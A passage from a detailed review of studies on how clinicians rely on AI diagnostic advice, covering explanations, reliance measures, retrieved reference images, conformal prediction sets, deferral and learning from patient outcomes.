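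Neither trial varied the reasoning that accompanied the advice, so they can't show whether fluent text made the errors more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. The review also describes an experiment showing that over-reliance doesn't require fluent text. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category from a supposed AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

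## How correct reliance is measured, and what reviews of the studies find

In their ultrasound study, Nicolson and colleagues judged reliance by comparing the model's error in estimating a foetus's age with the clinician's own. They couldn't sort the model's advice into right and wrong, as researchers can with most diagnoses, because either estimate could be off by anything from a day to several weeks.

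### Ten clinicians and an ultrasound model

Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated foetal age from the same 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. Their average error fell from 23.5 days when working alone to 15.7 days with the model's estimate, a statistically significant improvement. When they also saw similar earlier images as explanations, the error fell to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not significant (P = 0.6).

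The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would probably have done better by copying its estimates. They were at a disadvantage because sonographers aren't trained to judge a foetus's age by eye. They normally measure the foetus and compare the result with a growth chart.

With explanations, six of the ten clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. A rough 95% interval for the average change, calculated here from the ten individual results, runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

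Some of these changes had little to do with checking. One participant's estimates were within the model's suggested range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and that person's error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant, who said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The model was more accurate than the clinicians, so moving closer to its estimates was likely to help. But one other participant's error also fell by 7.1 days, even though they agreed with the model only about a third of the time.

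Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they gave this opinion only after the last stage. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, although a study of ten people could only have detected a very strong predictor. A hospital could not have used these results to decide which clinicians should see explanations.

### When following the model was justified

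The measure of correct reliance starts with whether the clinician's estimate moved closer to the model's. If it did, the clinician relied on the model. This reliance was justified if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. In symbols, with *t* for the true age, *m* for the model's estimate, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> for the clinician's first and second estimates:

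relied on the model: |*c*<sub>2</sub> − *m*| < |*c*<sub>1</sub> − *m*|

reliance was justified: |*m* − *t*| < |*c*<sub>1</sub> − *t*|

Reliance is correct when a clinician follows correct AI advice or rejects incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Suppose a foetus is 200 days old and a clinician first estimates 220:

| Model's estimate | Clinician's second estimate | Moved towards the model | Model was closer to the truth | Classification | Clinician's error |
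|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | 212 | Yes | Yes | Correct reliance | Falls from 20 to 12 |
| 206 | 220 | No | Yes | Under-reliance | Stays at 20 |
| 170 | 210 | Yes | No | Over-reliance | Falls from 20 to 10 |
| 170 | 225 | No | No | Correct reliance | Rises from 20 to 25 |

If the model's estimate is 170, a clinician who moves towards it halves their error but is classed as over-reliant, while one who moves away increases their error but is classed as relying correctly. Nicolson and colleagues intended this because they wanted to judge whether the clinician's behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. But the clinician could not have known which estimate was closer to the truth, so Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by outcomes still applies.

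The measure also ignores how far people move. A clinician who shifts from 220 to 219 because the model says 206 gets the same credit as one who shifts to 206. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also report the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the model's estimate that the clinician covers:

weight of advice = (*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>) / (*c*<sub>1</sub> − *m*)

For the clinician who moved from 220 to 212, it is 8/14, or 0.57.

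With explanations, correct reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images, and the average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Neither change was statistically significant. Among the remaining mistakes, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

Clinicians can score high on correct reliance without being able to tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones. Someone who always moved towards the model's estimate would be correct on every image where the model was closer to the truth, which was probably most of them. Chance can also raise the score. If a clinician's first estimate was unusually bad, their second would probably have been closer to both the truth and the model's estimate even if they had ignored the advice.

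### Why confidence rose but trust did not

When the clinicians saw explanations, their confidence rose significantly, but only by 0.06 points, while their trust in the model fell by 0.30 points, which was not significant. This may be partly because they rated their confidence for every image but their trust only once per stage. A rise of 0.06 points can be significant with 650 ratings per stage, but a fall of 0.30 points across ten ratings can easily be due to chance. The clinicians were also estimating the same images for the third time, which could have made them more confident even without explanations.

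Participants who found the explanations helpful gave more low and high confidence ratings and fewer in the middle. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these participants were using the explanations to decide when to be confident. That would be valuable if their errors were smaller on the images they felt more confident about.

The explanations may have failed to raise trust because they didn't resemble the way clinicians work. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. One complained that the highlighted areas often "bore no relationship to the test image", and another thought that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was enough explanation. Participants' comfort with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale over the course of the study.

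### Following and switching

The simplest way to measure correct reliance is to count how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. This doesn't require them to answer before seeing the advice, but the count can include cases where they would have given the same answer without it. In the ultrasound study, clinicians agreed with the model on 70% of images after seeing its estimate, but their own estimates were already within the model's range on 35% of images before they saw it.

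Switching rates avoid this problem by counting only people who disagreed with the advice at first. Wies and colleagues used them with the melanoma data. This restriction can leave few decisions to count. In Chanda and colleagues' study of cited sources, physicians were right at first and the advice was wrong in only 48 decisions.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, used a simpler switching score. They asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of 18 faces, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Changing a wrong answer to a right one scored +1, changing a right answer to a wrong one scored −1, and anything else scored 0. The average score is therefore the change in accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 18 of the geneticists to see the advice alone and 13 to see it with heat maps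 and a summary of which parts of the face had mattered:

| Average change after seeing the advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right, in points | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong, in points | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Accuracy in all cases, in points | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| Confidence when the advice was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the advice was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

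Sümer and colleagues conclude that the explanations prompted people to evaluate false predictions critically. The confidence ratings partly support this, since people with explanations became less sure of themselves when the advice was wrong. But they lost almost as much accuracy as the others, so any extra doubt rarely led them to the right answer. With so few participants, all the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

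An average switching score can also hide a lot of switching. If the advice corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten correct ones wrong, the average is zero, the same as if nobody had changed their mind. Reporting switches after right advice separately from switches after wrong advice would avoid this.

### Reviews of trust and of medical imaging

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ten studies its search found, published up to March 2023, that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies, made no clear difference in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation. None of the ten studies had a low risk of bias.

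Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. One of the most informative, by Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues, looked at 41 physicians and pharmacists considering chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when it explained them, but no better at identifying incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, clinicians sometimes skipped the explanations or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

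The second review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It found 51 studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI output for medical images. Of these, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

They also classified the results that the studies had measured directly:

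| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The 68% for decisions is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems, because some of those studies show only that AI advice helps. In one study that the reviewers cite as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points added by the heat map were not statistically significant.

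When the heat maps led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. If the other changes were improvements, the gain of 0.8 points implies that the heat maps changed only about 20 of the 875 decisions, which suggests that the surgeons mostly ignored the maps.

Some of the eight studies with a low risk of bias didn't test whether explanations improve decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians' opinions, and another tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood different kinds of AI output. Judging by the reviewers' descriptions, three compared explanations with advice alone: the neurosurgeon study, a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, and a study of geneticists that appears to be Sümer and colleagues'. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three, and more detailed explanations reduced it in the breast cancer study.

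The evidence on safety is even more limited. One study of ten clinicians found 86% compliance with the AI. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as compliance with deliberately incorrect predictions, which would be alarming, and in another as compliance with the AI's predictions in general, which might be reasonable if most were right.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases, altered images and explanations in clinical terms are more promising than heat maps. The best study they cite for this is an experiment in which 118 non-experts preferred altered images to two kinds of heat map and trusted them more. Two smaller studies did find better diagnoses, one with similar cases (16 participants) and the other with evidence for and against each diagnosis (10 participants). In larger experiments, similar cases did not improve the accuracy of Tschandl and colleagues'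 participants or Xu and colleagues' physicians.

The review also leaves out some of the most relevant experiments. Its largest study had 118 participants, so it can't include Jabbour and colleagues' trial with 457 clinicians or Prinster and colleagues' experiment with 220 physicians. Its search required terms related to surveys or questionnaires, which may have favoured studies of opinions. It also excluded explanations made by hand. This ruled out an experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice.

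Neither review calculated an average effect of explanations across studies. Ud Din and colleagues thought the studies differed too much in their images, explanations, designs and outcomes to combine in a meta-analysis.

### The brain scan trial

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans without AI, with the AI's predictions, and with both its predictions and marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. The participants came from ten countries, according to *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier version of the trial paper.

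The main result behind Yesil's headline is an odds ratio of 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who is right 75% of the time without AI, that would raise accuracy to about 85%. But this figure compares correct, explained advice with no AI. Correct advice would probably have raised accuracy without any marks, so the result doesn't show what the marks contributed. The comparison also leaves out cases where the advice was wrong.

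The trial also found that under-reliance reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did. This may be partly because the advice was right in 80% of cases, which gave people many more chances to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. Under-reliance can therefore reduce accuracy more even if people make mistakes more often when the advice is wrong. For example, if they make the wrong decision in 10% of cases with right advice and 30% of cases with wrong advice, under-reliance lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points (0.8 × 10%) and over-reliance lowers it by 6 (0.2 × 30%).

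### Scrambled explanations for insulin doses

Explanations could improve decisions through their content or simply by being present. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content matters by secretly giving clinicians nonsensical explanations.

Their software recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations list the ten items that most affected the dose, such as a recent blood glucose reading, and how much each raised or lowered it. To calculate these effects, the software changes parts of the patient's data, observes how the recommended dose changes, and fits a simpler formula to the results. He and colleagues also penalised explanations that contradicted medical knowledge, so the software minimises a sum of this form:

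mismatch with the model's doses + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *λ<sub>k</sub>* × (violation of medical rule *k*)

A larger *λ<sub>k</sub>* makes the explanation follow the rule more closely but may make it describe the model less accurately. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after a reduction in insulin. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. According to the revised explanation, it had raised the dose. If the original described the model accurately, the revision hid a fault that a clinician would have wanted to know about.

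Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases without AI, then with the recommended dose, then with the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists:

| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

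Compared with no AI, the reduction in error was statistically significant for explained advice but not for plain advice. He and colleagues infer that explanations may be indispensable in some situations. But plain advice reduced the error by 0.13 units and explanations reduced it by a further 0.12, so the two contributed about equally, and the difference between explained and plain advice was not significant.

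For the secret test, the researchers kept the recommended doses in ten cases but shuffled the explanations so that each item was shown with the wrong effect. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The benefit of explanations shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and responded to their content. Whether they made worse decisions is less clear, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. Some of the loss could come from lower confidence, which would be reasonable when an explanation makes no sense. The researchers also did not pair the scrambled explanations with wrong doses, so they did not test whether a bad explanation helps clinicians catch a bad dose.

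### Designs that change the result

The table shows how much adding explanations to AI advice changed overall accuracy in the main studies that allow the comparison:

| Study | How the explanations were tested | Change from adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | Always last | Error 1.4 days smaller |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Always last | +0.9 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Always last | +2.8 points |
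| Neurosurgeons, in Ud Din and colleagues | Always last | +0.8 points |
| He and colleagues | Always last | Error 0.12 units smaller |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Separate groups | +1.5 points (standard model), +2.3 (biased model) |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Separate groups | +0.7 to +2.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Separate groups | −8.1 to −4.2 points (first diagnosis) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Separate groups | +7.2 points |
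| Sümer and colleagues | Separate groups | −2.5 points |
| Carmichael and colleagues | Different cases for each format | −7 points |
| Kayser and colleagues | Different cases for each format | No significant difference |

In all five studies that showed explanations last, people did slightly better with them. The other studies found both gains and losses. The consistent gains could come from the explanations or, as in the melanoma studies, from practice with the same cases. Testing separate groups with and without explanations avoids this problem but requires many more participants, because clinicians differ so much from one another.

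The table excludes many studies because nobody in them saw the AI's advice alone. Sometimes the software makes it difficult to show the advice that way. For example, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial tool for head CT scans that lists the abnormalities it finds and marks them on the images. The list and the marks appear together, so, as with the boxes in colonoscopy, the study can't show what the marks add.

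The result also depends on how much of the advice is wrong, as the formula for joint accuracy implies. In Sümer and colleagues' study, a third of the advice was wrong, and advice alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points. If only a tenth had been wrong and people had responded to it in the same way, the gain would have been 0.9 × 19.0 − 0.1 × 21.3 = 15 points. But people might have checked the advice less if it had been wrong less often. A clinician may stop checking an AI after seeing it succeed a hundred times in a row.

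The studies in the table provide little evidence about time pressure. In the ultrasound study, clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate and 19.6 with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. But some clinicians in Naiseh and colleagues' research skipped explanations because reading them delayed the decision. Clinicians in a busy emergency department might skip them more often than in an experiment, so explanations might do less good there, and possibly less harm.

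Most participants also knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how much physicians relied on the advice. Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, reported significantly better diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues found no studies that measured what happened to the patients afterwards, or whether clinicians got better at judging the AI's advice over months of use.

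## Ways to support checking without explaining the model

A clinician can check a system's advice without knowing why the system gave it. Reference images of the suggested disease might help, as might a record of how often the system was right about similar patients. These aids don't describe the model's reasons, so they can't misrepresent them. But they help only if they lead the clinician to a different conclusion when the advice is wrong.

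### Two-factor retrieval

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested one such aid on chest X-rays. When the AI names a disease, the software shows the patient's X-ray with four others in which physicians have confirmed that disease. The clinician then judges whether the patient's X-ray shows the same disease. The two "factors" are the software's retrieval of suitable images and the clinician's recognition of a match.

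Two-factor retrieval, unlike a similar-case explanation, selects images only by their label, so the same four images would be just as useful for checking a colleague's diagnosis.

The participants were 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, recruited mainly through American hospitals. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Three X-rays came without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and the retrieved images. The AI was right in two-thirds of cases.

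| Right final diagnosis | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and heat map | Diagnosis and retrieved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| When the AI was wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

The top-right figure, which Solomon and colleagues round to 70% and call the highest overall accuracy, covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Across all cases, joint accuracy calculated from the table is about 55% with retrieved images, compared with 52% with either the heat map or the diagnosis alone. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so this advantage could easily be due to chance.

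When the AI was wrong, physicians did no better with the retrieved images than with the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians relied on their own expertise, because they did about as well as they had without AI. But as in Xu and colleagues' study of skin disease, physicians had got few of these cases right without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not change it.

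The choice of images may partly explain this result. All four show the disease the AI named, so a physician who receives wrong advice sees four good examples of the wrong disease. To reject the advice, they have to notice that the patient's X-ray doesn't match, then remember what the right disease looks like.

Solomon and colleagues also report that physicians with low confidence were right about 30% of the time with retrieved images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with heat maps. Retrieved images look promising for unsure physicians, who need help most, but the comparison is limited because physicians rated their confidence after seeing the aid. The low-confidence answers in each format therefore came from different mixes of physicians and cases, and the aid itself may have affected who felt unsure.

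### Accuracy on similar cases

Software could also tell clinicians how often the system has been right about similar patients. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with stating the system's overall accuracy, but in a non-medical task. The 272 participants, American adults recruited online, used details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

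The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the AI's mistakes. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, so cases that reach the same endpoint share characteristics. The researchers then calculated how often the AI had been right about the cases at each endpoint. A participant might see that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar people.

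| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to physicians, concluding that showing accuracy on similar cases improved decisions and showing overall accuracy did not. That fairly describes the groups shown those two measures, but the group shown ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as the group shown accuracy on similar cases. The similar-cases group also did only 2.5 points better than the group shown the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance, judging by the published standard errors.

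The experiment is most informative about wrong predictions. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 main cases. The researchers chose these so that half came with a low confidence score and a low accuracy on similar cases, which warned participants, and half came with misleadingly high ones. The next table shows how each kind of information multiplied the odds that people accepted the AI's prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone:

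| AI's prediction | Accuracy on similar cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | × 2.2 | × 2.1 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | × 0.55 | × 0.61 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | × 1.9 | × 2.8 |

People followed the figures, which helped when the figures were informative and did harm when they were misleading. Neither kind of information significantly changed how often people accepted the eight wrong predictions overall, so most of the improvement probably came from accepting more correct ones.

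In the original results, when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to accept the wrong prediction than people who saw no figure at all. They accepted it somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results don't support Gurney and colleagues' description of accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

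A well-calibrated system would probably do better, because fewer of its mistakes would come with high figures. But participants learned the right answer after every decision, which may have taught them how to use the figures, and clinicians rarely get feedback that quickly.

The closest evidence about clinicians is Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which physicians reasoned better about cases when they were told how accurate a language model's advice was likely to be. They saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. Because the physicians saw both, the trial can't show whether the case-by-case rating helped.

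### Performance figures for strep throat

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared performance figures directly with explanations. Strep throat is a bacterial infection that a swab can confirm, but clinicians who see patients by video usually can't take one. The 121 participants were American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who see patients this way.

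Each participant judged four patients with the help of the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist based on age and symptoms. They then judged four other patients from a description, a photograph of the throat and a simulated AI's diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one aid to accompany the diagnosis:

- Performance figures gave the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values next to those of the rapid strep test.
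- Feature contributions showed how much signs such as redness and pus had counted for or against strep.
- Example images showed two throats with the diagnosis the AI had given and two with the opposite diagnosis.

| | Centor score | Performance figures | Feature contributions | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Sensitivity | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Specificity | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
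| Agreement with the AI | – | 69% | 63% | 76% |

Sensitivity was almost the same with all three aids. Specificity was significantly higher with example images than with feature contributions, but neither explanation differed significantly from the performance figures. The very low sensitivity with the Centor score is a poor baseline, because the score gave patients who had strep only an 11% to 17% likelihood of having it, so it was natural to answer that they did not.

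The AI's diagnosis was right for every patient, although participants did not know this. Participants were therefore accurate whenever they agreed with the AI, so an aid that merely made people more compliant would have scored best. Participants relied on the AI too little, missing about four in ten of the infections it had identified. The experiment can't show which aid would help people reject a wrong diagnosis. No group saw the AI's diagnosis without an aid, so the aids may not have helped.

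Showing example images of both the AI's diagnosis and the alternative is still a promising variation on two-factor retrieval. Clinicians can compare the patient with both, which should make a wrong answer easier to notice.

Participants could also recommend a swab, which would largely settle whether the patient was infected, whatever they thought of the AI. They recommended one for 45% of uninfected patients when they saw performance figures, 51% with feature contributions and 40% with example images, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score. More testing takes time and money, but it is a sensible response to advice a clinician can't verify from a photograph.

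### Prediction sets

A system can give a prediction set instead of a single diagnosis. The set lists every diagnosis the system can't rule out at a chosen level of certainty. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building sets that contain the right answer at least as often as that level requires. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that returns the set {B, D} at 95%.

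Suppose a hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use to train the model. For each patient, the software records the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then takes the fifth-lowest of these probabilities as a threshold, because 95 of the 99 patients are at or above it. If the threshold is 12%, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 12%:

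| Model's probability | A | B | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 3% | 55% | 5% | 37% | {B, D} |
| Second patient | 2% | 94% | 1% | 3% | {B} |

If new patients come from the same population as the 99, the method guarantees that

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 95%

This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from real cases.

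The standard guarantee is an average over cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* interprets the set {B, D} as meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability, but the guarantee doesn't establish that for any particular patient. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 873 of 900 patients with common diseases (97%) and 77 of 100 patients with rare ones. That is 950 of 1,000 patients overall, which meets the 95% guarantee, but the sets omit the right diagnosis for almost a quarter of the patients with rare diseases.

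The guarantee is also an average over all the groups of patients that the hospital might have used to set the threshold. If many hospitals each used only 19 patients, the guarantee would hold on average, but at about one hospital in seven, the sets would contain the right diagnosis less than 90% of the time. If each used 999 patients, the sets would contain the right diagnosis between 93% and 97% of the time at nearly every hospital. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, which holds for any number of patients, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few.

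Stronger guarantees need more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method that aims to limit severe errors in three kinds of medical image. The method could certify an overall limit of 5% for two of them, but could not certify a 1% limit for any. Certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 severe cases, even if the method makes no errors on them. If the true rate of severe errors were 1%, a sample of *n* severe cases would contain no errors with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299. The method also corrects for testing several claims at once, which raises the number further.

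A clinician who sees the set {B, D} can look for a test that distinguishes B from D. A long set suggests that the model is unsure, but sets can also be longer than they should be. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for abnormal cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably contained the right class but often included unlikely ones too.

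*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 paid participants, who were not clinicians. On each of three tasks, some people worked without a list of possible answers, some saw a list of fixed length, and some saw a conformal set, which is a list that was shorter when the model's confidence was higher. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks. The experiment did not compare the sets with the model's confidence scores, which also show its uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

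A prediction set doesn't show when it has left out the right diagnosis. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often accepted the first diagnosis on a ranked list even when it was wrong. A formal guarantee might make clinicians even less likely to look beyond the list.

### Handing uncertain cases to the clinician

With deferral, the system gives advice only when it is confident enough and leaves the other cases to the clinician. This is meant to keep clinicians from following doubtful advice, but it also withholds doubtful advice that would have been correct.

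Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the hidden advice is wrong. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that clinicians decide correctly in 90% of cases after right advice and 50% after wrong advice. Suppose also that they would be right in 70% of the deferred cases on their own. If the AI is right in a share *p* of those cases, hiding its advice improves accuracy only when

0.70 > 0.90*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*)

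which means that *p* must be below 0.5. In this example, a system that withheld advice with a 60% chance of being right would make clinicians less accurate.

Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 experiment tested deferral under favourable conditions, because the researchers withheld mostly scores they knew to be wrong. Even so, clinicians recovered only part of their lost accuracy and still omitted needed treatments. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, reports that withholding predictions also reduced the harm to clinicians' diagnoses. A message that the system is deferring may itself influence clinicians, for instance if they take it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

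A real system has to identify its doubtful cases without knowing the answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested this on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. The model was 68% accurate on all the images and 85% accurate on the quarter it was most certain about. In that quarter, specificity was 98.5% but sensitivity was 61%, so the model still missed about four in ten of the abnormal images. Experts would have to read the other three-quarters. On images more like the training set, the model classified its most certain quarter perfectly.

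Another approach is to train a separate model to recognise and suppress poor predictions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* concludes that this can improve decisions in emergency departments, but the clinicians were simulated. Under one rule, they always accepted predictions for patients who were elderly or severely ill, or who had many medicines or chronic conditions, and accepted 20% of the rest. The results therefore depend on how realistic such rules are.

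The best result for deferral comes from breast cancer screening, where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. Health Imaging, a trade news site, reports that this raised sensitivity by 2.6 points and specificity by 1.0 point compared with a radiologist alone. The AI alone was worse than the radiologists on both measures, so the combination did better than either. One of the study's joint first authors works for Vara, a company that makes AI for breast screening. Deferral doesn't help radiologists check individual AI decisions, because no radiologist reviews the cases that the AI decides.

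### Learning from outcomes

Clinicians might also learn when to doubt a system by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, who averaged more than ten years' experience. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new treatment and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

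The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the treatment worked equally well in both groups. In the second, with 118, it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients, in percentage points.

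| | Effective treatment | Useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

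Physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the treatment worked better for them. In the first experiment, many of the other patients therefore went without a treatment that would have helped. Only that experiment measured physicians' general attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability, and neither significantly affected whom they treated.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, but the evidence against the labels was weaker than it seems. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With so few patients, the recovery rates of the two treated groups would often differ by 15 percentage points by chance alone. A physician who initially trusted the AI might reasonably have kept some of that trust. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to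 the system may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease.

The experiments also can't show how much physicians changed their minds, because the researchers did not ask for ratings before the first patient and the treatment figures are averages over all 60 patients. Physicians may have started with much more faith in the labels and lost some of it as they went through the patients.

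The physicians' misjudgment is harder to excuse in the second experiment. The average physician treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which should have been enough to suggest that the treatment was not very effective. Yet physicians rated its effectiveness at 47. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the recovery rate among treated patients. This suggests that many physicians judged the treatment by how many treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated patients.

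In practice, clinicians usually wait much longer for outcomes and see them for fewer comparable patients. A hospital could collect the outcomes centrally and report how often the system had been right about similar patients, so that clinicians would not have to rely on memory. But its records would have the same gap as the physicians' experience. If clinicians never treat the patients whom the AI labels unlikely to benefit, nobody will find out whether the treatment would have worked for them.

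## Whether the law should require that clinicians can check the basis of advice

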